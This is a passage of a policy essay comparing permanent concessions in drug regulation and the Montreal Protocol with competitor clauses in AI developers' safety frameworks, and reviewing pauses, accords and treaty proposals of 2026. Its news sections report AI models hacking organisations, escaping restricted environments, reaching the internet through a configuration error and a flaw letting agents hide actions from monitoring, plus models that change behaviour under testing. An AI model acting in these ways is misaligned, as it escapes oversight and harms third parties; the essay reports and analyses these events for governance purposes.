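The World Health Organization (WHO) grades medicines regulators from maturity level 1, where only some parts of a regulatory system exist, to level 4. Level 3 means a stable and well-functioning system, and level 4 means an advanced one that keeps improving, according to GMP Publishing's *WHO*. Senegal and Rwanda were the seventh and eighth African countries to reach level 3, which left more than 40 below it. WHO has said that roughly three in ten of the world's regulators function well. It publishes the names of those at levels 3 and 4 in its *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs)* (2026), dated 24 August.

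A small regulator that lacks the specialists to review a new drug's clinical trials can use a stronger agency's review. To help it choose one, WHO gives some agencies the status of WHO-Listed Authority. An agency must reach level 3 before it can apply, and must then pass a further performance evaluation. By August 2025, the listed authorities included 39 agencies (PAHO, *WHO designates new WHO-Listed Authorities*, 2025). WHO is extending the idea to medical devices, with a first interim list of 12 regulators (Eglovitch, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*, 2026).

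A regulator that relies on another agency's review remains responsible for its own decision, as WHO (2026) states for devices. This is sensible because only some evidence applies everywhere. A drug has the same chemistry in Dakar as in London, so a second laboratory would learn little by repeating the first one's work. But the first laboratory cannot tell whether a warehouse in Dakar is too hot or whether somebody is selling counterfeits there. The weaker agency can use its limited staff to check for these problems.

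Reliance fails when the product on sale differs from the one that the stronger agency reviewed, for instance because it comes from another factory. A regulator can check for this by comparing factory names and testing samples. Reliance also fails when the stronger agency makes a mistake that other regulators copy, and several countries then have to withdraw the same product at once. Repeating every review avoids copied errors but takes time. If a regulator usually reaches the same decision as a trusted agency two years later, its review delays patients' access to medicines and adds very little safety.

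### Concessions that never end

Article 5 sets an end date for each delay it gives developing countries, but not for the category of countries entitled to delays. A country had to pass the consumption test once, before 1999, and nothing in the article removes a country that has since grown rich. South Korea and Singapore are still in the category. When members added HFCs to the treaty in 2016, they reused the category and divided it into two groups. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, among the world's richest countries, got the slower schedule. Their limits begin in 2028, nine years after those of most developed countries.

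Part of the HFC concession is permanent. Developed countries must cut consumption by 85 percent by 2036, but the larger group of developing countries, which includes China, must cut it by only 80 percent, by 2045. The schedule sets no later date for the two levels to become equal.

A review can also lengthen a concession while appearing to leave it unchanged. In the review that the treaty required by 1995, members confirmed the ten-year delay for developing countries, but counted it from the schedule adopted in London in 1990, which would have ended CFC consumption in 2000. Rich countries had since moved their own deadline from 2000 to 1996, so the 2010 deadline for developing countries came fourteen years later.

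Exemptions for particular uses can last even longer. The limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide, do not cover quarantine or the treatment of goods before shipment, and that exemption has no end date. The treaty also allows companies to make CFCs and carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-depleting chemical, as raw materials for other products. Such exemptions make illegal production harder to recognise. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimated carbon tetrachloride emissions of 7,600 tonnes a year, more than a decade after the phase-out for uses that release it. An air sample cannot show whether the gas leaked from a lawful factory or an unlawful one. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* raises the same problem for CFCs.

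Medicines had the opposite kind of permanent tier, in which some regulators held a privilege they never had to re-earn. WHO used to call certain agencies "stringent", mostly because their countries belonged to an international body that harmonises drug rules. In 2019 it began replacing that label with a status that agencies earn through evaluation. Agencies on the transitional list have until 31 March 2027 to complete their evaluation, according to Devex's *WHO's new listed authority scheme and its benefits*. If WHO extends the list for those that have not finished, they will in effect keep the old label without having passed an evaluation. New listings will also need renewal, and a draft policy set their normal validity at five years or more, as RAPS's *WHO drafts policy on designating regulators* reports.

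### Writing the end into the concession

A single distant deadline is easy to postpone because no one finds out until too late that countries haven't prepared for it. The treaty handles this better for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced many CFCs, by phasing them out in steps. Developing countries had to freeze consumption in 2013, then cut it by 10 percent by 2015, 35 percent by 2020 and 67.5 percent by 2025, before ending it in 2030. If a country misses the 2015 cut, the others have 15 years' warning that it may also miss the 2030 deadline.

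After 2030 those countries may still use a little, averaging at most 2.5 percent of the baseline a year until 2040. They may use it only for a few purposes, chiefly servicing refrigeration, air-conditioning and fire equipment that already existed in 2030. Limiting the exemption to existing equipment is a good way to write it, because the need for it shrinks as the machines wear out. An exemption for all refrigeration would have let companies keep buying new machines that needed the chemicals.

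Some delays need no approval. A developing country that decided it was not in a position to license trade in HCFCs could give itself until 2005 to start. The members therefore did not have to argue about whether each country was really unable, though some unwilling countries could wait too. That drawback is acceptable when the delay is short and cannot be renewed.

For anything longer, the most important choice is what happens if the members cannot agree. Suppose 20 members decide by consensus whether a concession should continue, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of objecting to any proposal. The chance that nobody objects is about 12 percent (0.9²⁰). A concession that ends unless they agree to extend it therefore has about a 12 percent chance of surviving each vote, while one that continues until they agree to stop it has about an 88 percent chance.

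The Protocol contains both rules. A banned chemical can be put to an essential use only if the members decide to permit it, so the ban stays in place when they disagree. The quarantine exemption, however, continues until they decide to remove it. This difference matters because the members prefer to act by consensus. In July 2026 the Ozone Secretariat reported that a dispute over a seat on the compliance committee might force the first vote in the treaty's forty-year history.

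A drafter can combine several ways of ending a concession, but each needs somebody watching for signs of failure:

| Rule | How it can fail | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Final date with earlier steps | Members move the dates | They renegotiate the first step before it falls due |
| Income or capacity test, repeated every few years | Members stay just below the threshold | Reported figures cluster there |
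| End once promised help has arrived | Donors pay late, or recipients refuse suitable help | Money remains unspent while targets slip |
| Exemption for existing equipment only | Companies stock up before the cutoff | Sales jump in the last year |
| Review that must approve any extension | Beneficiaries control the review | Each extension cites the same obstacle as the last |

In the invented region, for example, the government could give poor plants five years to buy double-walled tanks. They would fit hand-operated valves at once, show by the second year that they had a loan, and order the tanks by the fourth. The government would check their income again in the third year. Any extension would last one year and need the consent of a board that included the plants' neighbours but not the owners.

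### Where AI is different

Ten years was a reasonable delay for refrigerator factories, but AI developers often replace their best models within months. A ten-year concession for AI would cover many generations of models that its drafters had never seen. It would have to be very short or end when a model reached a stated level of capability. If it ended at a capability level, a developer could prolong it by not testing for that capability or by testing badly, so someone else would have to run the test.

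Breaches are also harder to detect in AI than in ozone protection. CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for decades, and measurements from two monitoring stations were enough to trace much of the new emissions to a region of China. Training a model releases nothing comparable. Outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate its electricity use, but from those facts alone they cannot tell whether the computers are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

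About five years passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and its discovery, even though scientists could measure the gas. The ozone layer could withstand that delay because the damage depends on how much gas accumulates over many years. A similar delay might be far too long if a single AI model could cause a disaster.

Trade restrictions also work poorly for AI. Customs officers can stop a cylinder of gas and an airport can turn away an aircraft, but people can use an AI model in another country over the internet, and anyone who obtains its weights can copy them. Proposals to certify states for AI would therefore withhold something else, such as the specialised chips used to train models.

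## AI companies whose rivals do not follow the same standard

No treaty like the Montreal Protocol keeps careless AI companies out of the market, so each frontier developer has to decide how careful to be while its rivals may be less careful. Delaying a model to add safeguards makes that model less dangerous, but customers and researchers may move to a company that did not wait, and that company may then build the most advanced models. Because of this worry, some developers have included a competitor clause in their safety frameworks, which makes the company's duties depend on what its rivals do.

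### When it helps to stop alone

Suppose two companies are each close to building a model that could cause a disaster, and the more careful one is slightly ahead. Its model would have a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster if the company finished it now, or 2 percent if it first spent six months on safeguards. The rival's model would have a 10 percent chance either way.

Perhaps only the first such model matters, because whoever has it can use it to protect everyone from later ones. In that case, the risk is 4 percent if the careful company goes ahead and an expected 2 + 8q percent if it waits, where q is the chance that the rival finishes first. Waiting is safer only if q is below 25 percent.

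But perhaps each model could cause a disaster no matter which is finished first, like the viruses in the five laboratories. If the careful company goes ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is 13.6 percent (1 − 0.96 × 0.90). If it waits, the chance is 11.8 percent, even if the rival is certain to finish first.

The argument for going ahead therefore needs a reason to think that a careful company's lead makes everyone safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), offers one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he calls the "race to the top". He writes that other companies can adopt the safety techniques a leader publishes, and that a leader's good practices attract staff whom rivals also want. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in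 it. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field, and he adds in a footnote that a company in second place can raise others' standards too, though less powerfully.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad trade, especially if a company could set the same example from second place. If going ahead in the last calculation makes the rival hurry, raising its risk from 10 to 12 percent, the total risk becomes 15.5 percent. That is 3.7 percentage points higher than if the company waits, about twice the earlier difference.

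Going ahead also gives rivals an excuse. Two companies can each sincerely believe that the other is the careless one, and argue that stopping would hand it the lead. Both may continue even if they would rather stop together, just as the five companies on the estate might never build a wall they all want. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, seemed to reject this excuse in September 2026. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports his view that no competitive pressure among American companies could justify recklessness, and that companies should do what they can by themselves before turning to governments for international coordination.

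### How Anthropic split its standard in two

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other leading developers followed with similar documents. In the first two versions of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate protections, and it aimed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same.

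Even then, the promise had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote to the 2024 version, the company said it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

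The third version, which took effect in February 2026, made this exception central to the policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

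| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones | Show that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the threats | Show the same for well-funded teams |
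| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies and how the company monitors them | Show that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Log all critical development work, run ambitious security projects, test the models' alignment and publish the results | Show that neither a powerful state nor the company's own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

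In the first and third rows, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation continuously but makes no guarantee. In the last row, it expects to lead the industry but says it can't guarantee safety by acting alone. The unconditional part of the policy is therefore weakest for the models that would be most dangerous.

Non-compliance by others can make recommendations stricter. Anthropic advises developers to guard their model weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime. Developers would not need to guard against theft by one another if they all belonged to such a regime, but they need stronger security as more of them stay outside it.

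Anthropic has replaced its old firm limit with a promise to explain itself. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must acknowledge significant risks from its models even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's. It also publishes safety goals, which are not firm commitments, and grades its own progress on them. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer does not judge the results, so the company could comply on paper every year while its models became more dangerous.

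### The case that Appendix A leaves out

The policy's Appendix A contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automated research is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely.

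| Scenario | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
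| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic has not promised to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is the case that worries people most. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the table, and a note on version 3.1 on Anthropic's policy page (2026) confirms that it remains free to do so.

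The gap is wider because Anthropic may not know how careful its rivals are. The second scenario requires strong evidence about all of them, so doubts about one company are enough to release Anthropic. If Anthropic has three close rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all three meet it is only 51 percent (0.8³). Even if they all did, Anthropic would still need strong evidence of it.

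The promise in the first scenario can also expire while Anthropic is keeping it. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead, needs six months for safety work and regards a lead of less than two months as insignificant. After just over three months of waiting, its lead is no longer significant, so it may proceed with almost half of the work undone.

These details became more urgent in November 2026. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the evaluation group METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

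It is unclear whether this statement activates the appendix. A company's rate of progress can meet the threshold, but the promises apply when someone has a highly capable model or will have one soon. Anthropic did not say that any current model qualifies, though a model expected soon enough might.

Even if one does, Anthropic probably has no duty to delay it under the appendix. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a safe lead is hard to find, and strong evidence that every close rival has contained the risk is even harder to find. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this,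 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The threshold has a more definite effect on reporting. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must see the unredacted parts and comment publicly. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, must approve the choice. This arrangement is better than the one that failed in Gujarat, although the company still proposes its own reviewer.

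### Competitor clauses elsewhere

OpenAI's clause is in the version of its Preparedness Framework that it published in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape has changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
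- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company argues that some precautions are worth much less to society unless every relevant developer takes them. It presents these precautions as recommendations for the industry and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. It does not say how many others would have to adopt them, or what it will do in the meantime.

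The differences matter most when a company knows little about its rivals, which is usually the case because developers often keep key information to themselves. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it may relax its own standard, so it remains bound when it doesn't know. Anthropic has to match its close rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, so the same lack of information leaves it free not to. OpenAI's wording is therefore safer on this point.

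OpenAI's clause has its own weakness, because being more protective than a careless rival may require very little. If the rival has no protection against theft, even minimal security would be more protective. The third condition therefore has to provide most of the constraint, and only OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

The EU's Code of Practice has no competitor clause of this kind, but signatories may do less testing on a model that is similar to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment and had its risks accepted, or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A rival's reckless new release would not qualify as a reference model. Comparing with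 such a model is much safer than comparing with whatever is on the market, though the older models did not have to pass the full assessment first.

### The marginal-risk argument

Most competitor clauses rest on the same argument. A company compares the danger if it releases its new model with the danger if only its rivals' models are available. If the difference is small, it concludes that releasing the model does little harm.

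Suppose rivals' models already create a 10 percent chance of disaster, and the company's model would create a 4 percent chance by itself. If the risks are independent, the release adds 3.6 percentage points rather than 4, because in a tenth of cases a disaster would happen anyway. If the rivals' models created a 50 percent chance, the release would add only 2 points. Judged by the risk it adds, the same release therefore looks better when rivals are more dangerous.

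The added risk may be smaller still when one model can substitute for another. A person who wants help making a poison will use whichever model gives it, so a company that blocks such requests achieves little while an equally capable model answers them. The argument is sound in such cases, but it fails when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. If a company's AI agents break into a hospital's computers, the harm is no smaller because another company's agents might have attacked a bank.

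Repeating the argument can lead to a total risk that nobody would have accepted at the start. Suppose the risk from existing models is 1 percent, and companies consider a release acceptable if it adds no more than a tenth to the existing risk. If each release adds the full tenth, the first raises the total to 1.1 percent and the second to 1.21 percent. If four companies each release three models a year, the 24 releases over two years will raise the risk to almost 10 percent, even though each company can truthfully say that each of its releases made little difference.

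Honest mistakes can lower safeguards in a similar way. Suppose two rivals score their safeguards out of 100, each has promised only to stay above the other, and each underestimates the other's score by a tenth. Both can then keep relaxing their safeguards, each believing it is the more careful company. If the second company is at 60, the first estimates the second's score at 54 and relaxes to 55. The second then estimates the first's score at 49.5 and relaxes to 50. The first now estimates the second's score at 45 and relaxes to 46.

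Anthropic's procedure makes it harder to use the argument without explaining it. If the company considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on a marginal comparison to go ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how much the comparison mattered. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

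None of this stops total risk from rising, because each report can use a higher baseline than the last. A company could prevent this by choosing a fixed baseline, such as the risk at the start of 2026, and adding up every increase since then. It could also set a limit on the total, beyond which it would accept no argument based on marginal risk. A limit shared among companies would work better, but even one company's running total would show its board how much risk had built up through a series of small increases.

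### Whether Anthropic broke its promises

Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning promises well before the third version of its safety policy. In 2023 the company said it would define its ASL-4 safeguards by the time a model needed the level below, ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that it had not published the promised definition. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to its 2024 revision. It later added that its then-current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but Obsolete noted that the original promise also covered detailed early-warning tests.

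Anthropic changed the rule before the release, so it did not break the policy then in force. That is a weak defence against the complaint, because people who relied on the 2023 promise could not know that the company would revise it before it became inconvenient. A marked-up document on Anthropic's website showed the changes, but the main list of revisions did not explicitly mention this one.

The third version was a more open change, because Anthropic published the reason for it. There is also a respectable argument for withdrawing a promise one no longer expects to keep. A company that promises to stop and then carries on misleads everyone who planned around the promise, including regulators who thought a law was unnecessary. For the same reason, Professor Procrastinate should not accept a review he will never write. But if he declines, the editor can find another reviewer, whereas nobody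 else can make Anthropic's models safe before Anthropic trains them.

Anthropic also makes the choice sound less voluntary than it is by saying that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. By the test for separating the unable from the unwilling, Anthropic is mostly unwilling, because it could stop training new models if it decided to. Its real argument is that stopping would leave AI development to less careful companies. That may be a good reason, but it depends on Anthropic's own forecast about its rivals, and Anthropic profits from that forecast.

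Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's record mixed, because it made some sacrifices for safety but other decisions went the opposite way. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's proposal for a global mechanism to slow AI did not seem a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei probably wanted to go "full speed ahead". Later in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down for a while, which gives some evidence on whether they were sincere and whether slowing down helped.

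### The pauses and pledges of late 2026

If unilateral restraint is futile, we would expect a company that slows down to fall behind while its rivals carry on as before, and the public to be no safer. Several events between August and November 2026 are relevant to this prediction.

They followed a series of incidents that KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists. In July, OpenAI said that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and Anthropic found that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluations. Meta and Google later disclosed intrusions by their own models. All four companies therefore had reasons for caution that were independent of one another's example.

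In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment, according to Alex Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One of his two reasons was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

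Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. According to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026), Altman promised that day that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right but promised nothing comparable in that post.

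Altman's reply is the best evidence for the race to the top, because a direct competitor publicly matched a specific step within hours. However, Altman also said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, so it might have done something similar anyway. Letting evaluators in also doesn't slow a company down much, so the reply is little evidence of whether rivals would match a step that would slow them down more.

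### OpenAI's pause in September

Later that month, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) dates this to 20 September. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the rest of the month and had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, so the pause lasted about ten days if InfoCom's date is right.

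OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the open internet, using stored copies of web pages and simulated sites instead. Its former researcher Steven Adler had doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet would be worth the trouble for a company acting alone, since research teams would practically have to move into them. OpenAI found a less drastic method, which suggests that a company may overestimate how disruptive a precaution will be until it tries to design one.

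A model that cannot reach the internet during training cannot break into anyone's computers from there, whatever other companies' models do. This precaution therefore helps whether or not Google or xAI has taken it too. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI might have been following Anthropic, but its own incident is enough to explain the decision.

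The pause is weaker evidence about the consequences of falling behind. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it paused at a real competitive disadvantage and without knowing what standards its rivals were following. It therefore did not wait for assurance that they would pause too. But ten days is short even in this industry, and OpenAI was repairing a fault it had already found, so the pause does not show that it would stop to prevent one.

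### The White House Accord

On 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still on hold, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text asks each of them for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls on the models' capabilities and alignment, including protection against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the models themselves.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed.
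3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company acts on them.

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the signatories call these controls critical whether or not the law requires them, and that each commits to having them. The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing.

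*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Alessandro Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers controls, audits and oversight but not how fast companies may develop AI. The signatories include xAI and Meta as well as Anthropic, which is evidence against the idea that rivals will never accept a common standard. But several of them already had frameworks and testing teams, so this may be another case of shallow cooperation.

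The accord could become more useful if it produced evidence that the companies could show one another. Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors begins only when it has strong evidence about all of them, which outside audits could help provide. But if the audit results can stay private, Anthropic may learn little about its rivals from the accord. If the six companies agreed to exchange audit findings, through a trusted intermediary if necessary, they could bring the second scenario of Appendix A into force without changing its text. They would still need similar evidence about any close competitor outside the accord.

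### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then. The delay is a better test than OpenAI's pause because Anthropic chose to stop before anything had forced it to.

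The effect of a six-week delay depends on how close the rivals are. If Anthropic were three months ahead of the next American company, the delay would use up almost half of its lead. If it were one month ahead, it would fall behind. Amodei puts the usual American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. The loss may be smaller, since researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait.

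*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Avery Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. If each new model doubles the speed of research and a better one arrives every four months, the company will do only as much research in those 14 days as it could have done in seven with the new model. It therefore loses about a week in every four months, or 6 percent. The wait alone would slow research only slightly, but it gives evaluators two weeks to find problems before the model helps to build its successor.

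Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public, WPXI reports. One day's trading cannot show that caution is profitable, since other news may have moved the price, but the rise does not fit the claim that markets always make restraint unaffordable.

No other developer had announced a matching delay by early December. OpenAI's essay, published the same day, called for shared safety standards and for limits on how far AI may surpass people. No one could know within a week whether the lead will pass to a less careful company. If rivals use the time to overtake Anthropic and release models with weaker safeguards, that will support Anthropic's warning about stopping alone. If they delay their next training runs too, the case for waiting until everyone agrees will look much weaker.

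The evidence so far is against the broad claim that unilateral restraint is futile, because some precautions plainly work even when only one company takes them. But it does not refute the narrower claim that one company cannot slow the whole field. Anthropic has concluded that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and two of OpenAI's followed its own failures, so they are a poor test of what would happen if a leading company stopped for a year.

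### A promise for the missing case

A company can promise more than Appendix A does without promising to stop indefinitely while careless rivals continue. It could start by exempting some precautions from its competitor clause. Containing a model during training protects outsiders whatever rivals do, so a rival's carelessness is no reason to relax it. A competitor clause makes sense only for precautions that are less effective when rivals don't take them. For example, refusing to help with weapons achieves less if an equally capable model helps anyone who asks, and limiting the pace of progress achieves less if nobody else observes the limit.

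On the pace of progress, Anthropic could commit in advance to a delay of fixed length, even when its rivals are close and careless. It could promise to wait six weeks before training each model that advances the frontier, and to use the time for stated safety work. This would fill part of the gap in its appendix, and Anthropic has just voluntarily accepted one delay of that length.

It could then offer to wait longer if named rivals did the same. The offer would have to specify how long each company would stop and what would count as stopping. Evaluators inside each company could check that it complied. As with the wall on the estate, the longer delay would begin only once every company had signed. Amodei acknowledges that some ways of coordinating on pace are "legally challenging" and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to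 hold back products. A government that wants companies to slow down together could therefore start by telling them which agreements it will allow.

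## AI safety standards across states with unequal institutions

A government can decide which agreements its own companies may make, but their foreign rivals answer to other governments. An international AI standard therefore depends on many states, which differ in how well they regulate and in what AI activity takes place within their borders. Poor regulation can endanger everyone if a state's companies train the most powerful models, but it mainly endangers the state's residents if the state only buys AI services.

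### What each kind of state would need

Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts even France and Canada as states without a frontier developer. Published estimates put the models of France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below 10²⁶ training operations, the threshold for California's law.

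In a state with frontier developers, a demanding standard depends on a regulator that can examine an unreleased model and order the company to stop. The United States has the experts, the money and the courts, but the White House accord did not assign a federal agency to supervise it. China's government can stop almost any company, but its regulators answer to the Communist Party and may have to give way when the Party wants an AI company to succeed. Both countries have the money to regulate, so by the test for plant owners they are mostly unwilling rather than unable.

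Even a willing government might not find the experts it needs. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight works only if the overseers can judge what they oversee. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, most of them narrow enough for its reviewers to assess. None used generative AI. If a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, a regulator may be unable to assess it even with access to every file. Rost compares only six cases and accepts that they cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of badly designed institutions.

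Some states, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, host large data centres that foreign companies rent. A safety standard for these data centres depends on operators knowing who their customers are, counting their chips and turning away anyone without a licence. The host governments have little authority over customers abroad, and they earn money from the rent. Each government can also monitor only the data centres in its own territory. If the rules cover data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips, a developer could rent 900 at each of twelve sites in different countries, or 10,800 in all, and no site would need a licence. Training a model across distant sites is harder, but someone still has to add up the chips each customer rents across countries.

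Most states mainly use AI that others make. They cannot license or tax the developers, and they often have no more access to a model than any customer does. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies governing AI in their sample had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and that almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings. These states can still set rules for the hospitals, banks and public offices that use AI. But whether a model can produce sexual images of children, for example, depends on its training data and safety training, which these states do not control.

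### A regulator that China does not have

In 2024 Andrea Miotti and colleagues published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for preventing AI from causing human extinction. They want it to deal with the danger for at least 20 years through coordination between states, not by one state imposing its will. Its first phase would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their restricted environments, and require licences for large models. National regulators, independent of political decision-making, would enforce these rules and could shut down training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and sell its assets.

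China's political system does not provide a regulator that can resist pressure to relax enforcement. A Chinese agency might start by enforcing an AI safety treaty properly, then come under pressure to overlook an under-reported training run, and later to accept a weak safety test. China could break the treaty in this way without any official announcing it.

Local officials could be as much of an obstacle as the national government, because a successful AI company brings their city investment and prestige. Scientists have traced much of the new CFC-11 to the Chinese provinces of Hebei and Shandong. After China began a campaign for cleaner air in 2013, officials in both provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors.

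A treaty could require regulators to be competent and to produce findings that outsiders can check, without requiring them to be independent. China's civil nuclear regulators belong to ministries led by the Party, but they work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most accounts describe the sector as a success. Foreign AI inspectors could begin by training local staff and supplying equipment, which would also let them see how the local office works.

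The same approach would suit the United States, where a president or Congress may not want an independent AI regulator. But inspection only reveals a breach. China has a reason to keep a treaty while it needs foreign chips, but that reason will weaken as it learns to make its own. The United States already has less to lose by breaking a treaty. *A Narrow Path* leaves the risk of defection to its second phase, after the treaty's institutions exist, although states will probably want to know before they sign what happens to defectors.

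### Pausing on the advice of testers

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty", in which the condition concerns test results, not what other states do. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine a model at intervals during development once its training passed a set amount of computing power. If they found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that the developer paused. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud providers would report how much computing power their customers used.

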